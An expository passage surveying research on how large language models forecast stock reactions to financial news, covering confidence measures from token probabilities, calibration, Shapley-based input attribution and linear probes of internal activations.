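Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same test on twelve models and concluded that financial reasoning emerges as models grow. Nine of the twelve appear below. BERT and FinBERT share a design, but FinBERT's developer trained it further to classify the tone of financial text.

| Model | Weights | Days with a gain, initial reaction | Sharpe ratio, drift | Shares sold short per day |
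|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion (unconfirmed) | 93% | 2.97 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion (unconfirmed) | 93% | 1.66 | 6 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 90% | −0.33 | 8 |
| DistilBart-MNLI | under 400 million | 87% | 1.26 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 86% | 0.97 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 86% | 0.78 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 66% | −0.43 | about 0 |
| BERT | 110 million | 64% | −0.47 | about 0 |
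| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55% | −0.11 | 18 |

The initial reactions provide little evidence that larger models predict better. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4, and DistilBart did slightly better than Llama 2 70B with less than a hundredth of the weights. FinBERT beat BERT by 26 points at the same size, so the difference must come from training. However, FinBERT called three-quarters of the news neutral, which made its test easier. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The figure for GPT-4 comes from leaked industry reports, and the one for GPT-3.5 is based on the assumption that it is as large as GPT-3.

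GPT-4 leads more clearly on the drift, but much of its lead over GPT-3.5 comes from diversification. GPT-4's average daily return was 0.34%, against 0.29% for GPT-3.5. Its Sharpe ratio was far higher because its returns varied about a third less from day to day, and a portfolio with 20 short positions varies less than one with six. GPT-3.5 gave fewer "bad" verdicts, which may be because it answered more cautiously rather than because it understood finance less well.

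The Llama 2 comparison has a similar problem. The 7-billion-parameter version labeled almost nothing "bad". The 70-billion version beat it by 3.16 percentage points on earnings news, where the answer "good" loses money on average, but by only 0.13 on partnership news, where "good" is nearly always right. Lopez-Lira and Tang take the large gap on earnings as a sign that such news requires analytical reasoning. But a model that had only learned to label a headline "bad" when it sounds bad would produce the same gap.

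They also compared GPT-4 with a simpler method that doesn't question a chatbot. It uses an OpenAI model to convert each headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then fits a statistical classifier to the returns that followed earlier headlines. On overnight news, this method's portfolio gained on 84.6% of days for the initial reaction and had a drift Sharpe ratio of 2.53. In the drift, it gained on 59.9% of days, slightly more than GPT-4's 58.1%. On the scarcer news released during trading hours, its Sharpe ratio fell to 1.71, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4.

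Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret this as the advantage of language understanding over learned statistical associations. But the classifier learned from only six months of headlines at a time, or roughly 5,000 examples of daytime news, whereas GPT-4's training text probably included years of financial journalism. The result shows that GPT-4 needs no new examples for this task, but not whether it works out what the news means for a company's profits or has absorbed many associations between wording and price moves.

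On most headlines those two procedures would give the same answer, so a record of successes can't show which one the model uses. Headlines like the one about Humana are more useful because the tone and the likely effect on the share price point in opposite directions. Testing GPT-4 on several hundred of them would show whether it gets such cases right more often than a tone classifier does.

### Warning signs in earnings forecasts

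Li and colleagues looked for signs of a good forecast in how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, handled each text. They used 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies, issued in the year before and the year after the model's cutoff of April 30, 2023. For each release, the model picked the three sentences most relevant to forecasting, chose three financial ratios or trends, predicted earnings per share a year ahead and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The measure of error was:

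error = |predicted earnings per share − actual earnings per share| ÷ share price

The model's average error was 7.6% of the share price, 3.5 percentage points larger than that of professional analysts. The model correctly predicted the direction of the change in earnings 49.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for analysts. Kim and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 Turbo beat analysts on direction, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce that result, and Kim and colleagues have since withdrawn it.

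The model was more accurate when its three ratios matched the three measures that analysts most often forecast for that company. Its errors averaged 6.1% when all three matched and 11.7% when none did. Part of this difference reflects the companies themselves. Each match was associated with an error 1.5 points smaller, but this fell to 0.5 points after Li and colleagues adjusted for features of the press release, company size and the number of analysts. Errors were also smaller when the model picked more readable sentences and larger when it picked more negative ones.

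These signs combine into a score from 0 to 7. A forecast gets one point for each matching ratio and one point each if the chosen sentences are more readable, more forward-looking or more positive than the release as a whole. It gets another point if the stated confidence exceeds 0.7. The average error fell from about 13% at the lowest scores to 3% at the highest.

A fund could use such a score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but it should first test the score on new data. Li and colleagues chose the signs and tested them on the same press releases, which tends to make the signs look more reliable than they are. They also make no causal claim. A stable company may publish a clear report and have predictable earnings, so the model could choose readable sentences and forecast accurately without the choice improving the forecast. Their fullest regression explains only about 11%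 of the variation in errors.

### From token probabilities to uncertainty

A verdict of "good" hides whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, recover this information with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model must choose between two answers and gives one of them probability p, the entropy is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

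With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum, and certainty gives 0. For p = 0.9:

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits

For p = 0.6:

H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits

A probability of 0.6 is therefore almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Chen and colleagues mostly use a simpler quantity, the distance between p and 0.5, which they call inner confidence. It is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. It always ranks two-way answers from least to most uncertain in the same order as entropy does.

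Models sometimes give a little probability to tokens other than the two answers, so the answers' probabilities need rescaling to add up to 1. In the Norvale example, "good" had 0.70 and "bad" 0.28. Dividing 0.70 by 0.98 gives p = 0.71, an entropy of 0.86 bits and an inner confidence of 0.21. A model can also appear uncertain when it isn't if it splits its probability between two words for the same answer, such as "rise" and "increase". Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking for a single letter, A for positive or B for negative.

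The measure was tested on GPT-4o with 100,000 Reuters articles published between October 2023, the model's cutoff, and December 2024. The verdicts were sorted into five equal groups by inner confidence, and each verdict was compared with the share's return from that day's opening to its close. Accuracy rose steadily from about 51% in the least confident group to 64.7% in the most confident.

Some of that rise may not reflect forecasting. The articles appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., but the return is measured from the market's opening. An article published at 1 p.m. may report that the shares have already fallen 6%, and the model would then be confident and right without having forecast the fall. Chen and colleagues filtered articles by length, repetition and the number of companies mentioned, which would not remove articles like this.

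Their portfolio test avoids this problem by using overnight news and measuring returns from the next opening. Each month they chose the confidence threshold that had worked best in the past, then traded only on verdicts with confidence above it. None of these figures includes trading costs.

| Portfolio | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
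| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Dropping the verdicts with the lowest inner confidence, about 18% of the articles on average, raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 5.15, a statistically significant gain (t = 2.84). Fixed thresholds that dropped 10%, 20% or 30% gave ratios between 4.7 and 5.0, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the threshold each month. Small companies account for much of the result. Without companies smaller than the 20th percentile of the New York Stock Exchange, the ratio was 2.42 using only verdicts with high inner confidence and 2.04 using all verdicts.

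Lopez-Lira and Tang reported that their strategy's Sharpe ratio had fallen to 1.22 by early 2024, in the middle of the period that Chen and colleagues studied. The 4.24 isn't directly comparable, because the later study used a newer model, full articles and several times as many shares. But it does show that the drift after overnight news had not disappeared.

Confidence was lower for articles followed by volatile prices or unusually heavy trading, and on days with a lot of news across the market. It was higher for news about lawsuits. GPT-4's assessments of class-action news earned no significant return in the earlier study, so confident answers on a topic may not be accurate. But the two studies used different models and news categories, so only a direct comparison of confidence and accuracy within each topic would settle the question.

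### Why badly calibrated probabilities can still be useful

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh explain that this finding applies to models before developers fine-tune them for conversation. They tested 14 chat models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found that most were overconfident and that more accurate models were no better calibrated.

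The same probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well. For GPT-4 Turbo, the area under the ROC curve was 0.855, where guessing would give 0.5. Models that answered more questions correctly scored higher on this measure, and the weakest model, Falcon 7B, was close to guessing at 0.518.

Plaut and colleagues show with a simple example how both findings can hold. Suppose a model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. The probabilities are badly calibrated, since a wrong answer should not get 0.8, but a threshold of 0.85 separates the two groups perfectly. Ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities, which many distortions preserve. If fine-tuning tripled all of a model's log-odds, for example, a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.77 and 0.7 would rise to 0.93, making both too high but leaving them in the same order.

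GPT-4o's probabilities in the news test were heavily distorted. They clustered near 0 and 1, yet even the most confident fifth of verdicts was right only 64.7% of the time. One reason is that a token probability describes the next piece of text, so a model can be nearly certain that "A" is the right label for a cheerful article even though the share price depends on many other things. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the order of the probabilities. Small differences in inner confidence can reflect large differences in odds, since 0.490 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 and 0.499 to odds of 999 to 1.

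The order is reliable only if the distortion is similar across cases. If a model were far more overconfident about famous companies than about obscure ones, a ranking of all its verdicts would put famous companies at the top, even if it were no more accurate about them. Ranking each group separately would solve this if the researcher knew which groups to form. Setting a confidence threshold takes little data, at least for exam-style questions. Plaut and colleagues set theirs with 20 questions whose answers they knew, and the models scored better when they could decline to answer if their confidence fell below it.

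### Confidence stated in words

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is without access to its token probabilities. In the portfolio test, GPT-4o gave a number between 0 and 1 after each letter. Trading only on verdicts with high stated confidence produced a Sharpe ratio of 3.71, below the 4.24 for all verdicts, though the difference was not significant. Stated confidence contains some information, since its rank correlation with inner confidence was 0.74. Among companies above the 20th percentile by size, trading only on verdicts with high stated confidence gave a slightly higher ratio than trading on every verdict, 2.26 against 2.04.

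However, the stated confidence is a crude scale. GPT-4o answered exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, which makes fine ranking impossible. Its stated confidence also depends on which answer was sampled. Chen and colleagues took 500 articles on which GPT-4o was nearly undecided and ran each one 100 times, so that the letter it answered varied by chance. For the same article, stated confidence was on average 0.034 higher after an "A" than after a "B", about a third of the standard deviation of stated confidence in the full sample.

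In the earnings study, GPT-4 Turbo's average error rose from 7.1% of the share price before its training cutoff to 8.1% afterwards. Its stated confidence did not fall, so a user who relied on it would have had no warning that the forecasts had become worse.

The effect of earlier text also complicates token probabilities for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose that in seven runs out of ten the reasoning comes out favourable and the model then gives "A" a probability of 0.99, while in the other three it comes out unfavourable and "B" gets 0.99. Any single run shows an entropy of 0.08 bits, which suggests near certainty. Across all runs, the probability of "A" is about 0.70 and the entropy is 0.89 bits. Chen and colleagues express this as a sum:

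uncertainty given the article = average uncertainty once the reasoning is fixed + uncertainty due to which reasoning comes up

The final token's probability in a single run captures only the first term. The results come from GPT-4o answering immediately, and getting a comparable measure from a reasoning model would require repeated runs.

### Using probabilities to detect recall

High confidence can also be a sign of memory. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the daily returns of eleven stock indices on dates between 2018 and 2023, with no news or other context. When its answer was almost exactly right, its inner confidence averaged more than 0.45, compared with about 0.25 for less accurate answers. But inner confidence suits this task poorly, because there are many possible numbers to choose from, and an answer with a probability of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.45, as one with a probability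 of 0.95. The probability itself would have been a better measure.

Chen and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's average confidence about news in the year before its cutoff with that in the year after. If the model had been recalling how prices responded to the earlier news, it should have been more confident about that news. Confidence was slightly higher after the cutoff, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that the risk of look-ahead bias is relatively low when current models process daily news about individual shares.

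That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. GPT-4o's confidence was already close to its maximum of 0.5 on most articles, so recall had little room to raise it. An average over all news would also hide a small number of memorable cases like Kodak's. The baseline portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell from 5.71 in the year before the cutoff to 4.24 afterwards, which could reflect recall, a change in the market or chance.

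## Finding which parts of the input moved the prediction

Sorting forecasts by type of news shows where a model does well, but it can't separate cues that usually occur together, such as strong earnings and a cheerful press release. Researchers can separate them with input attribution, in which they edit the text, rerun the model and divide the prediction among the parts of the text according to how the output changes.

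### Deleting one passage at a time

Suppose an invented announcement contains two facts, that the company beat forecasts and that it raised its guidance (its own forecast of future earnings). A researcher runs the model on every version of the text and records the log-odds of "good" against "bad".

| Facts in the text | Log-odds of "good" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Beat forecasts | 1.0 |
| Raised guidance | 0.4 |
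| Both | 2.0 |

Deleting "beat forecasts" from the full text lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to 0.4, an effect of 1.6. Deleting "raised guidance" lowers them to 1.0, an effect of 1.0. These effects add up to 2.6, although the two facts together raised the log-odds by only 2.0. Each deletion also removes the extra benefit of having both facts in the text, called the interaction, so the sum counts it twice. The interaction is 0.6, because the facts add 1.0 and 0.4 on their own but 2.0 together.

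When cues overlap, so that either fact alone gives the full 2.0, deletion makes the opposite mistake and credits neither.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both mistakes by averaging each fact's contribution over the orders in which the facts could enter the text. "Beat forecasts" adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its share is 1.3. "Raised guidance" adds 0.4 or 1.0, so its share is 0.7. The shares add up to 2.0, and each includes half of the 0.6 interaction. With overlapping cues, each fact would get 1.0.

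Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply the general formula to language models:

share of input i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the model's output when the text contains only the inputs listed. The fraction is the proportion of orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and it is always one half when there are two inputs.

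The shares always add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects get identical shares, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. These properties are part of why Shapley values are also popular for explaining lending decisions. But splitting an interaction equally is a convention, so the 0.3 of log-odds it assigns to the raised guidance doesn't come from the model itself. The relative size of the interaction also depends on the scale. It is 30% of the total effect in log-odds but only 13% in probabilities, where the four outputs are 0.50, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.88.

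Random outputs also stop the shares from adding up. The formula uses the output for the same set of inputs several times, and some of these terms should cancel, but they don't if the model gives a different answer each time. Naudot and colleagues show that storing each answer and reusing it solves this and, for ten inputs, cuts the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. However, reusing answers makes the model look more consistent than it is.

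Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise, but it can take many runs when an interface returns only text. In the Norvale example, removing the navy contract lowered the probability of "good" from 0.70 to 0.62. A researcher estimating both probabilities by counting answers would need about 280 runs of each version before the difference reached twice its standard error.

### What to remove and what to put in its place

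Single words give the most detailed results, but deleting one can reverse a sentence's meaning or leave nonsense. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) prefer sentences because a sentence expresses a complete thought. But a sentence in financial news often contains two facts, as the Norvale headline does, so facts may be a better unit, although someone then has to decide where each fact begins and ends.

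The replacement matters as much as the unit. Deleting "raised guidance" leaves the text with no mention of guidance. Replacing it with "left guidance unchanged" gives the model new information, and replacing it with "cut guidance" compares good news with bad. The three edits can produce different effects, all of them correct, because each edit makes a different comparison.

Many studies instead replace each removed word with a blank, called a mask token. Small models such as DistilBERT were trained on text with such blanks, but most chat models were not. The Shapley calculation also requires versions of the input with many parts missing at once, and a press release with half its words blanked out is much less like a chat model's training text than a headline with one phrase deleted is.

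Testing every combination of passages takes 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than a million for twenty, which limits what a researcher can measure. Naudot and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, using lists of four to ten medical symptoms. The method varies three neighbouring inputs at a time and keeps the rest, so ten inputs need at most 64 runs. Its results were steadier than those from single deletions but less steady than those from testing every combination. It can't measure an interaction between the first and last sentences of a press release, because it never removes both at once.

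Researchers can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, an estimate from 1,500 combinations took 23.37 seconds per case. At that speed, explaining 10,000 headlines would take about 65 hours. A network trained to predict these values took 0.13 seconds per case, but it used the model's activations, which a closed model does not provide. Reruns take even more computation with reasoning models, since each one includes a new chain of reasoning.

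### Gradient methods

With access to the weights, a researcher can avoid most of these reruns. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a number in the input changes very slightly. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline such as a blank text. It moves the embeddings gradually from the baseline to the real text, measuring the gradient at each step:

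share of an input number = (its actual value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the way

A token's share is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. For a simplified example, let b and r rise together from 0 to 1 as the two facts enter the announcement, and suppose that the log-odds are:

log-odds = b + 0.4r + 0.6br

This formula reproduces all four outputs in the table. The gradient for b is 1 + 0.6r, which averages 1.3 along the path, and the gradient for r is 0.4 + 0.6b, which averages 0.7. The shares equal the Shapley values here, but a real network rarely follows such a simple formula between the endpoints, so the two methods usually give different shares.

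Computing a gradient requires working backwards through every layer, using the weights and activations, so people outside the company can't do it with a closed model. They also can't submit the intermediate steps, because an embedding halfway between a blank and "beat" doesn't correspond to any text. The method typically takes dozens of passes through the network, even for a long document. But the intermediate embeddings are as unlike the model's training data as a heavily masked press release is. Researchers can apply the same calculation to a model's internal features instead of its input.

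### Finding interactions among many inputs

Shapley values hide interactions between inputs by dividing their effects among those inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says an actor's work "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, so the reader can't see that the two words are positive only together.

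Testing every combination is rarely possible. In a document with 100 sentences, there are about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX narrows the search by rewriting the output as an average plus or minus a series of terms. For the two-fact announcement, this gives:

log-odds = 0.85 ± 0.65 (beat forecasts) ± 0.35 (raised guidance) ± 0.15 (interaction)

The sign for each fact is plus if the text includes it and minus if it doesn't. The interaction's sign is plus if the text includes both facts or neither, and minus if it includes only one. If the text includes only "beat forecasts", the result is 0.85 + 0.65 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 1.0, as in the table. Doubling 0.65 and 0.35 gives the Shapley values, and multiplying 0.15 by four gives the interaction.

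With 100 inputs there are 2^100 possible terms, but SPEX assumes nearly all are close to zero. It chooses which inputs to mask so that the terms combine into a limited number of sums, many of which contain only one large term. It then repeats the runs with certain inputs switched from present to absent or the reverse. Each switch may flip the large term's sign, depending on which inputs the term involves, so the pattern of flips identifies those inputs. The masks follow an error-correcting code, like those used to send data over noisy connections, so a few misleading outputs don't ruin the result.

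Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study how GPT-4o mini answered an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values pointed to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

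SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it uses the fact that when a group of inputs has a large interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns. ProxySPEX runs the model with random sets of inputs masked, trains a set of trees to predict the output from which inputs are present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On a small sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

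Both teams score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on new random masks. They call this faithfulness, but it measures only agreement with the model's outputs on masked text. A high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation would predict the effect of a realistic edit, such as changing "raised guidance" to "cut guidance". Both teams also used token probabilities or the scores behind them. With only the model's text, researchers could need to repeat each of the thousands of runs hundreds of times to estimate those probabilities.

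Interactions read off trees can also be wrong if the trees imitate the model poorly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) developed ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and it can add a correction estimated from the gap between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. For interactions, they recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, the correction can add more noise than it removes unless the researcher runs the model a very large number of times.

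Even an accurate list of interactions may be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) critically assesses SPEX, which Yu helped to develop. In one test, researchers compared the interactions SPEX found with passages that people had marked as necessary to answer a question. Because those people had only listed the passages, their answers can't confirm that the model combined them as SPEX reported. Sanchez and Yu also found no evidence that different users would interpret the interactions in the same way.

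### Methods that need only text

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, avoid deleting words altogether, partly because, as Chen, Ko and colleagues explain in a presentation, removing one word may not change anything meaningful. LAMP first has the model classify a text, state a probability, list the factors behind its answer and give each a weight. It then makes small random changes to the weights, sends them back with the same text and asks for a new probability. After many repetitions, it fits a linear formula:

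stated probability = b₁ × weight₁ + b₂ × weight₂ + … + error

A large coefficient means the stated probability changes strongly with the weight of that factor. Across four models from 2024 and 2025 and three classification tasks, the formula explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in stated probabilities. The highest figure was for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews.

The text never changes during this procedure, so LAMP doesn't measure the influence of the news. A model told to give the navy contract more weight may raise its probability only because it is following the instruction. If the model leaves Norvale's name off its list of factors, LAMP can't show that the name mattered.

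Chen, Ko and colleagues partly address this by rewriting the texts, for example changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging". The model then gave new weights and a new probability, and the formula usually predicted that probability better than simple baselines did. However, both the weights and the probability came from the model's statements. The test shows that they change together, but it doesn't show that the factors produced the answer, and Chen, Ko and colleagues do not claim that they did.

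Rezaee and colleagues train a separate network, the surrogate, on a large collection of the model's prompts and responses. The surrogate learns to give genuine pairs a better score than mismatched ones, such as a prompt paired with part of the response to another prompt. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. Once trained, this second network can explain a response without further requests to the original model.

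This method suits a written analysis better than a one-word forecast, because a word like "good" contains almost nothing to match. It also relies on association. If an analysis discusses the navy contract, the surrogate may select the sentence about the contract even if the forecast depended on the company's name. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. They also periodically fine-tune the surrogate on the original model's responses to shortened prompts, because those prompts differ from the ones it was first trained on.

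### A controlled test with earnings announcements

A researcher who writes the texts can avoid damaged sentences and vary the cues independently. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) did this with invented announcements. Each gave the company's earnings per share, the analysts' consensus forecast, the share's return over the previous 20 days and a sentence of commentary. The model had to predict whether the share price would react positively or negatively the next day.

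Khaybullina kept the actual earnings fixed and changed the consensus, so that the same earnings either beat or missed it. Earnings of $2.00 a share beat a consensus of $1.70 and miss one of $2.30. The previous return was either positive or negative by the same amount. The commentary was either favourable, as in "I feel optimistic about this announcement", or unfavourable, and the prompt included a statement that the commentary contained no new facts.

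Combining 24 sets of figures with eight combinations of the three cues and two section orders gave 384 scenarios. Each of the six models answered every scenario once with A for positive and B for negative, once with those labels swapped, and once with U for up and D for down. Control questions brought the total to 2,016 prompts per model.

The table gives the average change in the probability of a positive answer, in percentage points, when each cue switches from negative to positive. Results are averaged over the two A/B labelings. The last two columns show how often swapping the labels reversed the verdict and how often the model correctly identified whether earnings beat or missed the consensus.

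| Model | Momentum | Tone | Earnings surprise | Reversed by label swap | Recognized beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.24 | 4.02 | −0.15 | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.55 | 30.39 | −0.19 | 6.8% | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.27 | 6.46 | −0.08 | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.01 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 83.3% | 54.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.77 | 45.01 | 6.57 | 17.7% | 84.4% |
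| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.65 | 9.84 | 86.80 | 2.3% | 95.8% |

In five of the six models, tone moved the forecast more than the earnings surprise did, although in one of the five, TinyLlama, the tone effect was indistinguishable from zero. The sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, was the largest model and relied overwhelmingly on the surprise.

The last column helps explain the small earnings effects. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and SmolLM2, TinyLlama and the smallest Qwen model could barely tell a beat from a miss, so their small effects can't come from recognizing the surprise and giving it little weight. Phi-3.5-mini usually could tell, but tone still moved its forecast about seven times as much as the surprise did.

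Swapping the labels showed that some models were partly responding to the letters. TinyLlama reversed its verdict in 83.3% of scenarios even though the financial information was the same. The ranking of cues also changed with the labels. SmolLM2 relied most on tone when A meant positive and most on momentum when B did. Averaging over both labelings reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that a preference for one letter cancels out.

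Another control added an irrelevant detail about the colour of an office. It moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's forecasts by an average of 7.5 points, ignoring direction, compared with 4.3 for tone. Attribution would rank tone as that model's most important financial cue, even though the office colour moved its forecasts more.

The version of a model matters too. Khaybullina used compressed copies, with weights stored at lower precision. On 48 prompts, the compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B's probabilities differed from those of an earlier full-precision setup by an average of 15.6 points. The prompts were not a random sample, but the difference is much larger than any effect in that model's row.

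All six models are small and well behind current ones, so the results don't show how GPT-6 or Claude would treat the same announcements. The design would work on those newer models with few changes.

### Influence is not accuracy

Khaybullina measured what moved the forecasts but could not check whether they were right, because the announcements were invented and had no share returns to compare them with. A model that follows momentum may therefore be making a mistake, or it may have learned a pattern that holds in real markets.

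To explain a track record, a researcher can calculate Shapley values with accuracy as the output. Suppose a model predicts the reaction to thousands of real announcements from after its training cutoff, and is right 50% of the time with neither momentum nor the earnings surprise in the text, 51% with momentum alone, 54% with the surprise alone and 53% with both. Adding momentum raises accuracy by one percentage point if it is added first and lowers it by one if it is added second, so its share, the average of the two, is zero. Adding the surprise raises accuracy by four points if it is added first and two if it is added second, so its share is three. Momentum may have changed hundreds of forecasts without making the model more accurate overall.

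This calculation works when the researcher deletes information, because the real return is still the right outcome to compare with the forecast. If the researcher instead reverses an earnings surprise, the calculation fails because nobody knows how the market would have reacted to the reversed news.

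## Probing what the model's internal states contain

Deleting the earnings figures from an announcement can show that a forecast depended on them, but not what the model computed from them. The model may have calculated that earnings beat the consensus, or only reacted to the presence of large numbers. Khaybullina asked each model in a separate prompt whether earnings had beaten the consensus, but a model that can answer that question doesn't necessarily make the comparison while it forecasts. A probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from activations, lets a researcher look for the result of that comparison in the activations produced during the forecast.

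### Training a probe

To find out whether a model represents an earnings beat, a researcher collects several thousand announcements and labels each one 1 for a beat or 0 for a miss. None of the announcements should contain a phrase such as "beat expectations", because the probe could then succeed by detecting those words. The researcher runs the model on each announcement and saves its activations at the last position, one list of numbers per layer, which requires an open-weight model.

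The next step is to fit a separate logistic probe for each layer. With 4,096 numbers per layer, the formula is:

probability of a beat = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. The sum s is the log-odds of a beat. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.3, s would be 0.8 and the probability of a beat 0.69. Training sets the weights and the constant to give the correct labels high probabilities, usually with a penalty for large weights. It doesn't change the language model itself.

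A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit almost any labels for 4,000 announcements, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training announcements doesn't show that the activations contain the information. The test announcements should come from other companies and later dates. Similarly, when Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained linear models to predict county statistics from activations in *Revealing economic facts*, they made sure that no state had counties in both the training and the test data.

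Comparing layers can suggest where the model works something out. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) used probes to read how far into the future a text looks. When a phrase stated the time horizon, the probe could use it immediately. When the model had to infer the horizon from an activity, the probe did best only after the layers that made the inference. If beats became readable only in the middle layers, that would suggest the model compares the two figures there. However, the differences between layers are often small. Buckmann and colleagues got their best results from layer 25 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, but only layer 5 was much worse among the other layers they tried.

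### Control tasks

Some companies beat forecasts nearly every quarter. If the activations identify the company, a probe can score well by learning which companies usually beat forecasts, even if the model never compares a company's results with the forecast.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this kind of memorization. They were studying ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that identified each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. Because a random label has nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only memorize it. They then calculated:

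selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer of its own, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than probes on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

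For earnings, a researcher can toss a coin for each company and use the result as the label for all of that company's announcements. No probe can predict the coin toss for a company it has not seen, so the same companies must appear in the training and test data. The researcher can do this by splitting the announcements by date, and can use the same split for the real task. Here are invented results for two probes, where guessing would score 50%.

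| | Real labels | Random company labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Probe B | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

Probe A is more accurate but provides weaker evidence that the model registers a beat. It can recover arbitrary company labels 70% of the time, so much of its 85% could come from memorizing which companies usually beat. Probe B can barely recover such labels, so memorization explains little of its 80%. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead measures how much lower the error is on the real task than on the control, as a percentage of the control error. This is 50% for A (15 against 30) and 56% for B (20 against 45), so B still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

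Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes only that researchers can't tell what the probe used. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked one kind of probe as the least selective, while other tests suggested the opposite. It suggests this happened because activations may identify each word clearly, which makes random word labels easy to recover with any probe. Activations probably identify companies clearly too, since the announcement names them.

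A stricter control shuffles the real labels among each company's own announcements. This preserves how often the company beats forecasts but breaks the link between labels and particular quarters, so a probe that relies on the company's record will do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a model's written reasoning. All 50 of its probes beat the control, with an average gain in area under the ROC curve of 0.28 for activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

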